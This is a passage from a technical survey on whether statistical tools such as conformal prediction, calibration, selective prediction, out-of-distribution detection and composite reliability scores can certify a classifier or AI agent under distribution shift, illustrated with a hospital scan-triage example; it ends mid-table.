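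Barber and colleagues tried these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, aiming to cover 90% of outcomes. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, while the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9% after they shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, so drift seems to explain the shortfall. When they used American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how votes would change in all the other counties, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of outcomes.

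All this still requires some prior knowledge of how the data change. Barber and colleagues write that if the new case is nothing like the earlier data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss term, but every interval then includes all possible values.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can restore the full guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration score its importance weight w(X_i). They also give the new case's own weight to an infinite score, so the scores and their shares of the total weight are

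$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_j w(X_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_\infty(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(X_j)+w(x)}$$

The threshold for a 90% target is the smallest score at which the shares add up to at least 90%. Coverage in deployment is then at least 90% if the weights are correct and the inputs overlap.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils (wing sections), and created a shift by resampling the test cases. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, against a target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. With weighting, coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

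Even with only five input variables in these data, one of the two classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from deployment. That implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) also notes that weighted intervals depend on estimated weights. Barber and colleagues add that if the data haven't shifted, the method loses its guarantee when the estimated weights are wrong, whereas their own fixed weights don't reduce coverage.

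When relevant calibration data are too scarce, the formula sensibly includes every answer in the prediction set. Suppose 1,000 calibration scans include just one from the new scanner, which supplies 40% of deployment scans. That scan gets a weight of 0.4/0.001 = 400, and the calibration weights add up to 1,000. For a new scan from the same scanner, the infinite score has a share of 400/1,400, or 29%. This is more than the permitted 10%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains both answers. The guarantee holds, but the radiologist learns nothing from the sets for 40% of deployment scans. The threshold is still infinite with two or three calibration scans from the new scanner and becomes finite with four.

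Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies the coverage a user gets from a single calibration set. Cruder bounds depend on the largest weight. In one of the paper's examples, the weight is about 21 for a rare kind of input and 0.99 for all others, so these bounds are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that the weights' actual effect depends on how much they vary and on their average over the part of deployment where they are largest. In the same example, the effective sample size formula gives a loss of only about a sixth of the data. A few heavily weighted cases are therefore tolerable if they are also rare in deployment.

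### Preparing for the worst shift in a set

A hospital that can't estimate the weights may still be able to put an upper bound on the size of the shift. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) finds the threshold that keeps coverage on target for every distribution within a chosen divergence of P. It proves that this worst-case threshold is the ordinary threshold for a higher coverage level, which depends on the target and the size of the shift but not on the data. For total variation distance, the higher level is the target plus the size of the shift, according to *When Environments Shift* (2026). The table shows the results for 999 calibration scans and a 90% target.

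| Shifts to cover | Calibrate for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 900th smallest score |
| KL divergence up to 0.021 | 95% | 950th smallest |
| Total variation distance up to 0.08 | 98% | 980th smallest |
| KL divergence up to 0.108 | 98.5% | 985th smallest |
| Total variation distance of 0.10 or more | 100% | Infinite, so every set contains every answer |

The second row is the hospital's stability margin of 0.021 in another form, because at a 95% level the prediction sets are roughly the classifier's usual answers. Conformal prediction can also provide a larger margin by returning more answers. But if 40% of scans come from a new scanner, the distance is at least 0.4, and no useful sets can cover every shift of that size.

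Cauchois and colleagues choose the size of the shift by searching the calibration data for regions of inputs where coverage is poor, then taking a divergence large enough to bring coverage there up to the target. They reason that future data may well differ from today's as much as parts of today's data differ from each other. They call this well motivated but still heuristic. It is a reasonable default for changes in the mix of patients, but the calibration data contain no region that corresponds to a new scanner.

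Conformal intervals seem to need some protection even against modest shifts. Cauchois and colleagues simulated shifts in nine regression datasets by giving more weight to test cases further along the main direction in which the inputs vary. The target was 95% coverage, but ordinary conformal intervals often covered less, sometimes much less, even when the reweighting was slight.

Divergences register a huge shift when every score changes slightly to a value that never occurred before. Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) instead use the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move a little and a small share of scores to change arbitrarily. *When Environments Shift* describes their approach as one of the two main ones. If scores may move by up to 0.05 and another 3% may change in any way, the hospital can calibrate at 93%, taking the 930th smallest score, and then add 0.05. This suits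 a scanner that makes all images slightly noisier, but the hospital must still justify both limits.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) bounds the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance, which separates the effects of covariate shift and concept shift. The method trains the model to reduce this bound and reweights the calibration cases. On six datasets, it reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%, and its sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. This is a good result for prediction, but the sets are smaller partly because the guarantee is weaker. A gap of about 3 points could leave a hospital that targets 90% coverage with only 87%.

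If the hospital has only unlabelled deployment scans, it could treat the classifier's own answers as correct and calibrate on those. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) gives lower bounds on coverage for this approach when the inputs typical of each class move by a limited Wasserstein distance. An improved version in the paper replaces some of the classifier's less certain answers with random ones. On three standard image datasets, it reduced the loss of coverage but returned larger sets. The limit on movement is needed because, in the bad world, calibrating on the classifier's own answers would count its mistakes as correct.

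### Adjusting the threshold in use

If correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, the hospital can adjust the sets as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working rate α_t, and update it after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a 10% target miss rate, a miss then lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

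They prove that after T cases, for any data whatever,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

where α_1 is the starting value. If the hospital starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 scans, the average miss rate is at most 11.8%, whatever has happened to the scanners, patients or labels. After 1,000 scans, it could still be 28%. A step size ten times larger reduces the uncertainty at 1,000 scans from 18 percentage points to about 2, but each miss then lowers α_t by 4.5 points, so the sets grow and shrink abruptly.

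The guarantee holds without any assumption about the data because α_t can fall below zero, and then the set includes every answer and can't miss. Suppose the classifier became worthless, so that every set except the full one missed. Starting from 10%, α_t would fall below zero after 23 misses in a row. From then on, the method would return the full set about nine times in ten and a wrong set otherwise. Coverage would settle at the promised 90%, but the hospital would never get a useful answer.

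The adaptive method does better on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. They showed results for the four stocks where a fixed threshold failed most clearly, such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12. On the four shown, its coverage stayed within the range expected if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing.

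The guarantee applies only to long-run coverage, so coverage could be 100% for months and then poor for several weeks. Gibbs and Candès derived a short-term result, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that it assumes a known size of shift, a particular kind of random process and a model that is never refitted, none of which is reasonable to expect in practice. The 2022 paper drops these assumptions and bounds the distance between the working rate α_t and the best rate over shorter periods. This gives a bound on coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with α_t.

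*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier errors to match the updated model, so the prediction sets adapt faster. It keeps the same long-run guarantee because the proof depends only on how α_t responds to hits and misses, which means the guarantee would also hold for a method that builds much worse sets.

Adaptive methods could work well for triage, where a radiologist reads every scan anyway and supplies the correct answer. But the guarantee depends on feedback collected after installation, so it can't help a hospital decide whether to install the classifier.

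### Finding the cases where the model fails

A modest number of labelled deployment cases can help adjust a model's probabilities as well as set a new threshold. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* uses some of these cases to train an audit model that predicts whether the original model is right about a given input. The method uses these predictions to adjust the original model's probabilities, then calibrates the prediction sets on the remaining labelled cases. When there are only two possible answers, knowing that the original model is likely wrong also shows which answer is likely right. If the audit model estimates that the original model has only a 10% chance of being right about a scan it called urgent, the adjusted probability of "not urgent" is 90%.

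The researchers tested the method on Camelyon17, with 90% of images from the hospital used in training and 10% from another hospital. They grouped test images by how often the original model was right about similar ones. With 2,000 labelled cases from the mixture, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.1% of all images but only 24.1% of the least reliable group. The main version of audited conformal prediction covered 89.9% of all images and 89.7% of the least reliable group. Its sets averaged 1.03 answers, against 1.04 for ordinary conformal prediction, but they were larger for the least reliable group (1.32 against 1.13).

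With only 200 labelled cases, the audited method covered 63.6% of the least reliable group, far more than the ordinary method's 17.9% but well short of 90%. The main version of the method guarantees only average coverage, and the improvement for difficult cases is an empirical finding.

Another version calibrates for groups that the audit model defines, so its guarantee for the truly unreliable cases depends on how well the audit model identifies them. At a 90% target, guaranteed coverage for these cases falls by 1.1 times the share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group, divided by the share that are truly unreliable. If the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases and 10% are truly unreliable, guaranteed coverage for the unreliable cases falls by 22 percentage points to 68%.

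The average guarantee holds here because the calibration cases come from the deployment distribution. If that distribution changed again, keeping the guarantee would require new labels.

### Is coverage a safety margin?

A coverage figure alone can't serve as a safety margin, because prediction sets can reach it without being useful. A program could return both answers for a random 90% of scans and an empty set for the rest. It would have 90% coverage under every possible distribution, without using calibration data or looking at the scans. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule out such a certificate, because the program never gives a single answer that could be wrong.

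The same experiments with audited conformal prediction show how much prediction sets with similar coverage can differ. These results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The researchers corrupted a tenth of the photographs and used 200 labelled cases.

| Method | Coverage | Average number of labels | Coverage of least reliable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 90.2% | 2.0 | 48.9% |
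| Audited conformal prediction | 90.8% | 3.9 | 84.9% |
| Conformal prediction with a retrained model | 91.1% | 9.1 | 90.6% |

The retrained model has the highest coverage in both columns, so anyone comparing only coverage would choose it, but it achieves that coverage by ruling out fewer than one label in ten on average.

Coverage also differs from the error rate that the hospital wanted to limit. A set with both answers always contains the correct one, so all the errors occur on the other scans. If half the scans get both answers and the other half get one, 90% coverage allows a 20% error rate among the single answers. A hospital that acts on those answers could therefore exceed its 10% limit even though it meets its coverage target. It would need 95% coverage or a separate guarantee for the single answers.

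Spare coverage is a better candidate for a margin. If the hospital calibrates at 98% and needs 90%, it has 8 percentage points to spare, so its coverage stays at or above 90% under every shift with a total variation distance of up to 0.08. Spare coverage and distance are both differences between probabilities, so they can be compared directly, and the threshold is the same for every model. Apart from sampling error, spare coverage can therefore serve as a safety margin for a stated set of shifts. But anyone can increase it by adding answers to the prediction sets, so it means little without the size of the sets, and it can never exceed 10 points when the target is 90%.

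The hospital can measure the size of its prediction sets in deployment without labels. If the share of scans whose set contains both answers rose from 10% to 40% after a change of scanner, the hospital would see that the classifier had become less useful. But the classifier could also be confidently wrong on every scan from the new scanner, in which case the sets would stay small and none would contain the correct answer.

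## Can a model's own confidence serve as its safety margin?

Conformal prediction starts from the probabilities that a classifier gives to its possible answers. A hospital could also use those probabilities directly, either by accepting any answer with 99% confidence or by concluding from a high average confidence that the error rate is low. Confidence doesn't require labels, so the hospital can compute it for scans from any scanner, including one not used in testing.

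### Where confidence comes from

The last layer of a neural network gives each possible answer j a score z_j, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The usual measure of confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If the logits are 2.2 for "not urgent" and 0 for "urgent", the confidence is 90%.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting values, and its confidence comes from their averaged probabilities. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar input, the average is less confident. People often estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often it gives the same answer.

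A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is correct on 80% of the scans to which it gives 80% confidence. Researchers measure miscalibration by grouping predictions by confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE). A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on labelled data. Dividing by 2 in the example above lowers the confidence from 90% to 75%.

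Calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that calls every scan "not urgent" with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated if one scan in ten is urgent. It meets the hospital's 10% limit but never flags a bleed.

Still, calibration in deployment would give the hospital a bound on its error rate. Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, so if c̄ is the average confidence on deployment scans,

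$$R_Q(h)\le 1-\bar c_Q+\text{ECE}_Q$$

If the classifier's average confidence is 94% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is at most 3 percentage points, its error rate is at most 9%. But the hospital needs labels from deployment to measure the ECE there, and a low ECE in testing may not hold in deployment. In the two-worlds argument, the classifier has the same confidence in both worlds but different error rates, so it can't be calibrated in both.

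### What a shift does to calibration

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared softmax confidence, temperature scaling, ensembles and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities. With every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift increased.

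Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated confidence on the original test data, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose significantly under larger shifts. When Ovadia and colleagues shifted the advertising data by replacing categories at random, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction. Ensembles did best in most experiments, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Most methods were also highly confident about images that belonged to none of the classes.

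More recent results are similar, at least for small image classifiers. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 19 kinds of corruption. Under the four kinds of random noise, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points. A network with that gap and an average confidence of 90% would be right 52% of the time. These networks use designs several years old, so the gap may differ in size for the largest current models.

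In a separate test with smaller average errors, Kalita and Singh estimated accuracy on corrupted images. Estimates from average confidence were off by 9.1 percentage points on average, and those from average thresholded confidence were off by 4.9. The hospital has only 5 points between its test error and its limit, so neither method is accurate enough to certify its classifier.

Confidence was better at ranking predictions than at estimating accuracy. For the 14 networks, its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.92 on clean images and 0.835 across all the corruptions. Confidence can therefore help choose which cases to send to a person, even when it is far from the actual accuracy. Medical images may be less predictable, since Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no single confidence score was best across all the shifts.

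### A threshold for abstaining

A selective predictor answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the hospital uses the classifier's answer only if its confidence is at least 90%, and the classifier has just two confidence levels, both calibrated in testing. The table compares the test with the trauma unit from the earlier example, where half the scans are urgent.

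| Scans | Confidence | Share in testing | Error in testing | Share in trauma unit | Error in trauma unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 70.5% | 12.2% | 29.5% | 45% | 4.4% |
| Not flagged | 98.4% | 87.8% | 1.6% | 55% | 12.7% |

The rule works well in testing, where the classifier answers 87.8% of scans and gets 1.6% of those wrong. In the trauma unit, the same rule accepts scans it should flag, and the error rate among unflagged scans is 12.7%, above the hospital's limit.

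If the hospital knows that only the share of urgent scans has changed, it can correct this. The odds that a scan is urgent, before anyone looks at it, have risen from 1:9 to 1:1, so the hospital multiplies the classifier's odds of "urgent" by 9. Confidence becomes 95.6% for flagged scans and 87.3% for the others. The classifier then answers only the flagged scans, with an error rate of 4.4%, and abstains on the remaining 55%.

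*Available Guardrails* measured this effect on requests to a virtual assistant. The system sorted each request by what the user wanted, and the researchers required an error rate of at most 10% among the requests it answered. When they raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%, the old rule's error rate rose to 24.7%. They then tried several repairs, and also tested a different kind of shift that made some confident right answers wrong without changing the requests.

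| Shift | Repair | Error among answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with exact class frequencies | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 13.3% | 68.7% |
| Outcomes changed, 5% severity | New labels from deployment | 8.7% | 51.7% |
| Outcomes changed, 10% severity | New labels from deployment | No certificate | None |

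Reweighting brought the error back within the limit only when it used the exact frequencies, which practitioners would have to estimate in deployment. Reweighting also can't help when only the outcomes change, as in the earlier example of randomly flipped labels.

A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was slow to detect changed outcomes. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of shifts of 2.5% severity. Such a delay is hard to avoid. The hospital would need about 540 labelled scans to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 7.5% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it labelled one scan in twenty, it would scan nearly 11,000 patients before it had enough labels.

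Even without a shift, a selective predictor needs a certificate based on labelled cases. The method in *Available Guardrails* fixes the threshold and counts the errors among answered cases in a fresh sample. It issues a certificate if a predictor with an error rate at the limit would be unlikely to make so few errors. With the hospital's figures of a 5% true error, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, 179 answered cases give an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups at once requires 450 cases in each group, or 13,407 if the true error is 9%.

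Abstaining can also make a system much less useful. One of the classifiers in *Available Guardrails* identifies skin lesions with 86% accuracy. With a 10% error limit, it could answer only 52% of cases on average, or 46% when each of the seven lesion types had a separate certificate.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution detector examines the input rather than the answer. It scores how much each scan differs from the training data, for example by measuring distances between the network's internal features, and the system abstains when the score is too high.

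A perfect detector of unusual inputs would solve part of the two-worlds problem. It would reject every scan from the new scanner, and the error rate on the remaining 60% of scans would be 5% in both worlds. But in the good world, the classifier reads all of these unusual scans correctly, so rejecting them would give up 40% of the hospital's answers for no benefit. The detector also wouldn't catch the 5% of familiar scans that the classifier misreads, or an ordinary-looking scan whose correct label has changed.

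Real detectors are far from perfect. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10 networks, softmax confidence separated ordinary images from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 0.89, and from photographs of other kinds of objects with an AUC of 0.853. A detector based on distance between internal features did about as well on the house numbers and worse on the other objects.

Suppose the hospital's detector has an AUC of 0.89, and its scores for familiar and new scans follow normal distributions with equal spread. To keep the error rate among answered scans at or below 10% in the bad world, the detector would have to catch about 96% of scans from the new scanner. At that setting it would also reject about half the familiar scans, so the hospital would get answers for less than a third of all scans.

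Better detectors are possible, but training only on ordinary inputs limits what a detector can learn. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that detection may be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. For example, no detector can perfectly separate ordinary and unusual inputs if they overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) considers a setting in which they never overlap. In that setting, detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This condition is demanding because any particular network can represent only some rules.

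Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary and unusual inputs don't overlap, every rule is available, and there is no limit on the number of training examples. This disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unusual inputs always lie further than some distance τ from ordinary ones.

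A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unusual input, and with enough examples it rejects very few ordinary ones. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number could be enormous for whole images, because filling a space with thousands of dimensions takes many small balls. The hospital would also have to know that a gap exists, and a scanner that changes every image only slightly may not leave one.

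### Does a stable answer deserve more trust?

A classifier's answer looks fragile if rotating a scan by two degrees changes it. Kalita and Singh used this idea to build a consistency score. They altered each image in six mild ways, including a small rotation, a slight blur and a little noise, and combined the share of alterations that left the answer unchanged with the average change in confidence. They then asked whether this score found errors better than softmax confidence does.

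On clean images it did worse for every family of models, over 201 evaluations with three random seeds per configuration. For convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, its AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

The reason lies in the logits. Let γ be the lead of the largest logit over the next one, and Δ the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. For the answer to change, the top logit must fall and a rival must rise until together they have closed the gap. If they move by a and b, then a + b must be at least γ, and a + b is never more than √2 times √(a² + b²). An answer can therefore change only if

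$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The original output already contains the lead γ, so consistency can add information only through Δ. But among images with similar leads, the size of Δ separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

Consistency did help when noise had inflated the classifier's confidence. Blurring an image removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blur alone had an AUC of 0.878 under noise, against 0.753 for the lead. Adding consistency to a combined error detector also helped, but mainly when the detector had learned from labelled examples of similar noise. When the detector had trained only on clean images, the gain was 0.009, so a hospital couldn't rely on it for a shift nobody had seen before.

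Stable answers can also be wrong. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans in which some diseases were rare, and tested them on a set with equal numbers from each class. One network recognised only 12% of drusen cases (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers for these scans were as stable as any others. To check that the rarity of a class could cause this, they cut two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs to 2% of their training images. The network trained on this reduced set recognised the two classes only 9% of the time, yet 82% of the small alterations left its answers to those images unchanged.

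Kalita and Singh also set a useful standard for any score computed on clean data and claimed to predict performance under shift. It should predict better than clean accuracy, which is already available. Across 13 models, the ranking by clean accuracy almost perfectly matched the ranking by performance on corrupted images (rank correlation 0.99), and consistency added almost nothing to the prediction.

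A candidate safety margin should have to pass the same test. The standard is lower for shifts like the one in Camelyon17, where models with the same test accuracy performed very differently at a new hospital. A better score would be valuable there, but its inventor would need results from several new hospitals to show that it works.

### One prompt or the whole system

Agreement among repeated answers raises a further problem. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) studied it in *Realized versus Population Reliability* using Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model. They collected 30 answers to each of 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each problem, the most common of the first ten answers became the candidate, and each of the other 20 scored Y = 1 if it matched the candidate and Y = −1 otherwise.

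The certificate works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of it on each new answer matching the candidate, so that after n answers the gambler has

$$M_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1+\lambda Y_t)$$

If the model gives the candidate at most half the time, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore certifies, with a 5% risk of error, that the model gives this answer more than half the time. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe averaged over five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and with this average, ten matches in a row are enough to reach 20.

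The certificate succeeded on 24% of the problems, nearly all of them problems on which the first ten answers had mostly agreed.

| Agreement among first ten answers | Problems | Average later agreement | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 60 | 15% | 0% |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 37 | 33% | 3% |
| Over 50%, up to 70% | 16 | 43% | 6% |
| Over 70%, up to 90% | 11 | 87% | 73% |
| Over 90% | 26 | 98.5% | 100% |

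Over all 150 problems, however, later answers matched the candidate only about 42% of the time, so the claim that the model agrees with its candidate more than half the time on average across AIME problems looks false. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested that claim, counting each problem as one piece of evidence, and did not certify it in any of their resamples of the problems.

The 24% are not mistakes, because each certificate concerns one problem and none went to the 101 problems where at most half of the later answers matched. But they are not evidence that the model is reliable on AIME. On GSM8K, which has much easier school problems, the two claims agreed because the model nearly always repeated its answer.

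Asking the same question repeatedly adds limited information about the average over problems, because answers to one problem are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, n answers to one problem are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. On AIME, ρ was 0.48, so 20 answers were worth about two, and a million would be worth only slightly more. For a fixed number of answers, the estimate is most precise when each answer is to a different problem.

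Even the claim about a single problem covers only whether the model's answers agree. The model's most common answer was correct on only 38% of the AIME problems, and a model that reliably makes the same mistake would get the same certificate as one that reliably solves the problem.

A hospital can likewise use the classifier's confidence, which is a score for one scan, to decide which scans the classifier should answer. To support a claim about the whole system, such as that at most 10% of those answers are wrong, the hospital needs checked answers for many different patients, such as the 179 in the earlier calculation. Running the classifier 179 times on slightly altered copies of one scan would not be a substitute.

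## What is lost when several reliability measures are combined into one score?

Accuracy, coverage and confidence each miss failures that another measure might catch, so developers can combine several such measures into a composite score. A hospital could use this score to compare classifiers or reject any that score too low. Whether a good score certifies anything depends on how the developer combines the measures.

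### Five properties in one average

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, give image classifiers five scores between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** on test data from the training distribution.
- **Shift robustness**, which is accuracy on shifted data divided by test accuracy, averaged over three shifted datasets.
- **Adversarial robustness**, which is the same ratio for images that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the model.
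- **Calibration**, which is 1 minus twice the average expected calibration error.
- **Out-of-distribution detection**, which is the AUC for telling ordinary images from unrelated ones, averaged over four detection methods.

The "holistic reliability score" is a weighted average of the five:

$$s_{\text{HR}}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i s_i$$

Corso and colleagues think the weights should depend on the application, but they use equal weights throughout. They evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: identifying animals in wildlife photographs, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting tumours in Camelyon17. Among models trained with similar methods, most pairs of properties were weakly related, with one explaining less than 20% of the variance in the other. The clearest exception was that models that were more robust to shift also tended to be better calibrated.

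This independence is a good reason to measure all five properties, but it also makes their average a poor guide to any one of them. If five scores are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of 1/√5 with their average, so the average explains only a fifth of the variance in each.

Suppose classifier A scores 0.95 on four properties and 0.45 on the fifth, while classifier B scores 0.85 on all five. Both average 0.85. If A's weak property is shift robustness, its accuracy falls from 95% to 43% on shifted data, while B's falls from 85% to 72%. If A's weak property is instead adversarial robustness, and nobody has a motive to tamper with scans, the hospital might reasonably prefer A.

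The earlier program that calls every scan "not urgent" with 90% confidence would beat both. If one scan in ten is urgent, both in testing and under the shift, the program scores 0.9 for accuracy and 1 for calibration. Its two robustness scores are also 1 because its answer never changes. It can't detect unusual images, but it still gets 0.5 on that measure because guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Its average is (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.88. No sensible developer would submit this program, but a hospital that accepted any classifier scoring above 0.85 would have to accept it.

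Corso and colleagues don't propose such a threshold, because what counts as reliable enough depends on the context. They acknowledge that the average loses detail, and they offer it as one tool among several. Their reason for averaging over the three shifts instead of taking the worst case is less convincing. They wanted the models with the highest scores to do well on all three, but the worst case would have served that purpose better, because a model can raise its average with good results on two shifts despite a bad result on the third.

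The score was more useful for comparing training methods. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the best score by an average of 0.12 over the best baseline, and fine-tuning large pre-trained models raised it by about 0.08. Fine-tuning helped less on Camelyon17, mainly because the fine-tuned models had low adversarial robustness there. Corso and colleagues had to go back to the separate scores to explain this.

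### Twelve metrics for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues, whose twelve metrics for AI agents came up at the start, also calculate an overall score. They ran each agent five times on every task. If p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, and there are T tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

Two agents can have the same 60% accuracy but very different consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task has a consistency of 0.04 over very many runs. (With five runs, the formula would give about 0.23 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance.) The first agent is much easier to use safely, since people can learn which tasks not to give it.

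The consistency score averages this with measures of whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. The robustness score averages three ratios of accuracy under a disturbance to ordinary accuracy, each capped at 1. The disturbances are failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is 1 minus the mean squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The overall score is the plain average:

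$$\mathcal R=\tfrac13\left(\mathcal R_{\text{Con}}+\mathcal R_{\text{Rob}}+\mathcal R_{\text{Pred}}\right)$$

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

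On the separate metrics, most models coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they would fail. A hospital that wants the classifier to pass doubtful scans to a radiologist needs the second ability, which neither the overall score nor the predictability score shows separately.

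The robustness ratio can also be higher for an agent that makes more errors. An agent that solves 40% of tasks with or without the disturbance has a ratio of 1.0, while one that falls from 90% to 81% has a ratio of 0.9, even though it solves about twice as many tasks under the disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues use ratios to separate reliability from capability, which helps developers find out what makes an agent's performance drop. But a certificate concerns the error rate after the shift. Multiplying the ratio by ordinary accuracy gives the accuracy after the shift, and therefore the error rate, whereas averaging the two does not.

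### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a safety score:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{Saf}}=1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times\mathbb E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as failing to check a customer's identity. A language model looks for violations in the record of each task and rates the severity of each one, with each rating counting as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

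The overall average excludes the safety score because averaging would obscure rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on consistency, robustness and predictability but causes severe harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average from 0.90 to 0.92.

The safety score, which is also an average, has the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as the agent that causes severe harm in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, so readers can tell the two agents apart.

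The severity weights are also partly a matter of convention. The instructions to the language model describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the metric treats that rating as medium and gives it half the maximum weight.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, so a good score on other measures can't compensate for any deterioration in it. A certificate works more like this than like a combined score.

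### Mean, product or minimum

The table compares four ways of combining scores. Classifiers A and B come from the earlier example, and C is excellent on four properties but poor on the fifth. The weighted mean puts half the weight on the fifth property.

| Classifier | Scores | Mean | Weighted mean | Product | Minimum |
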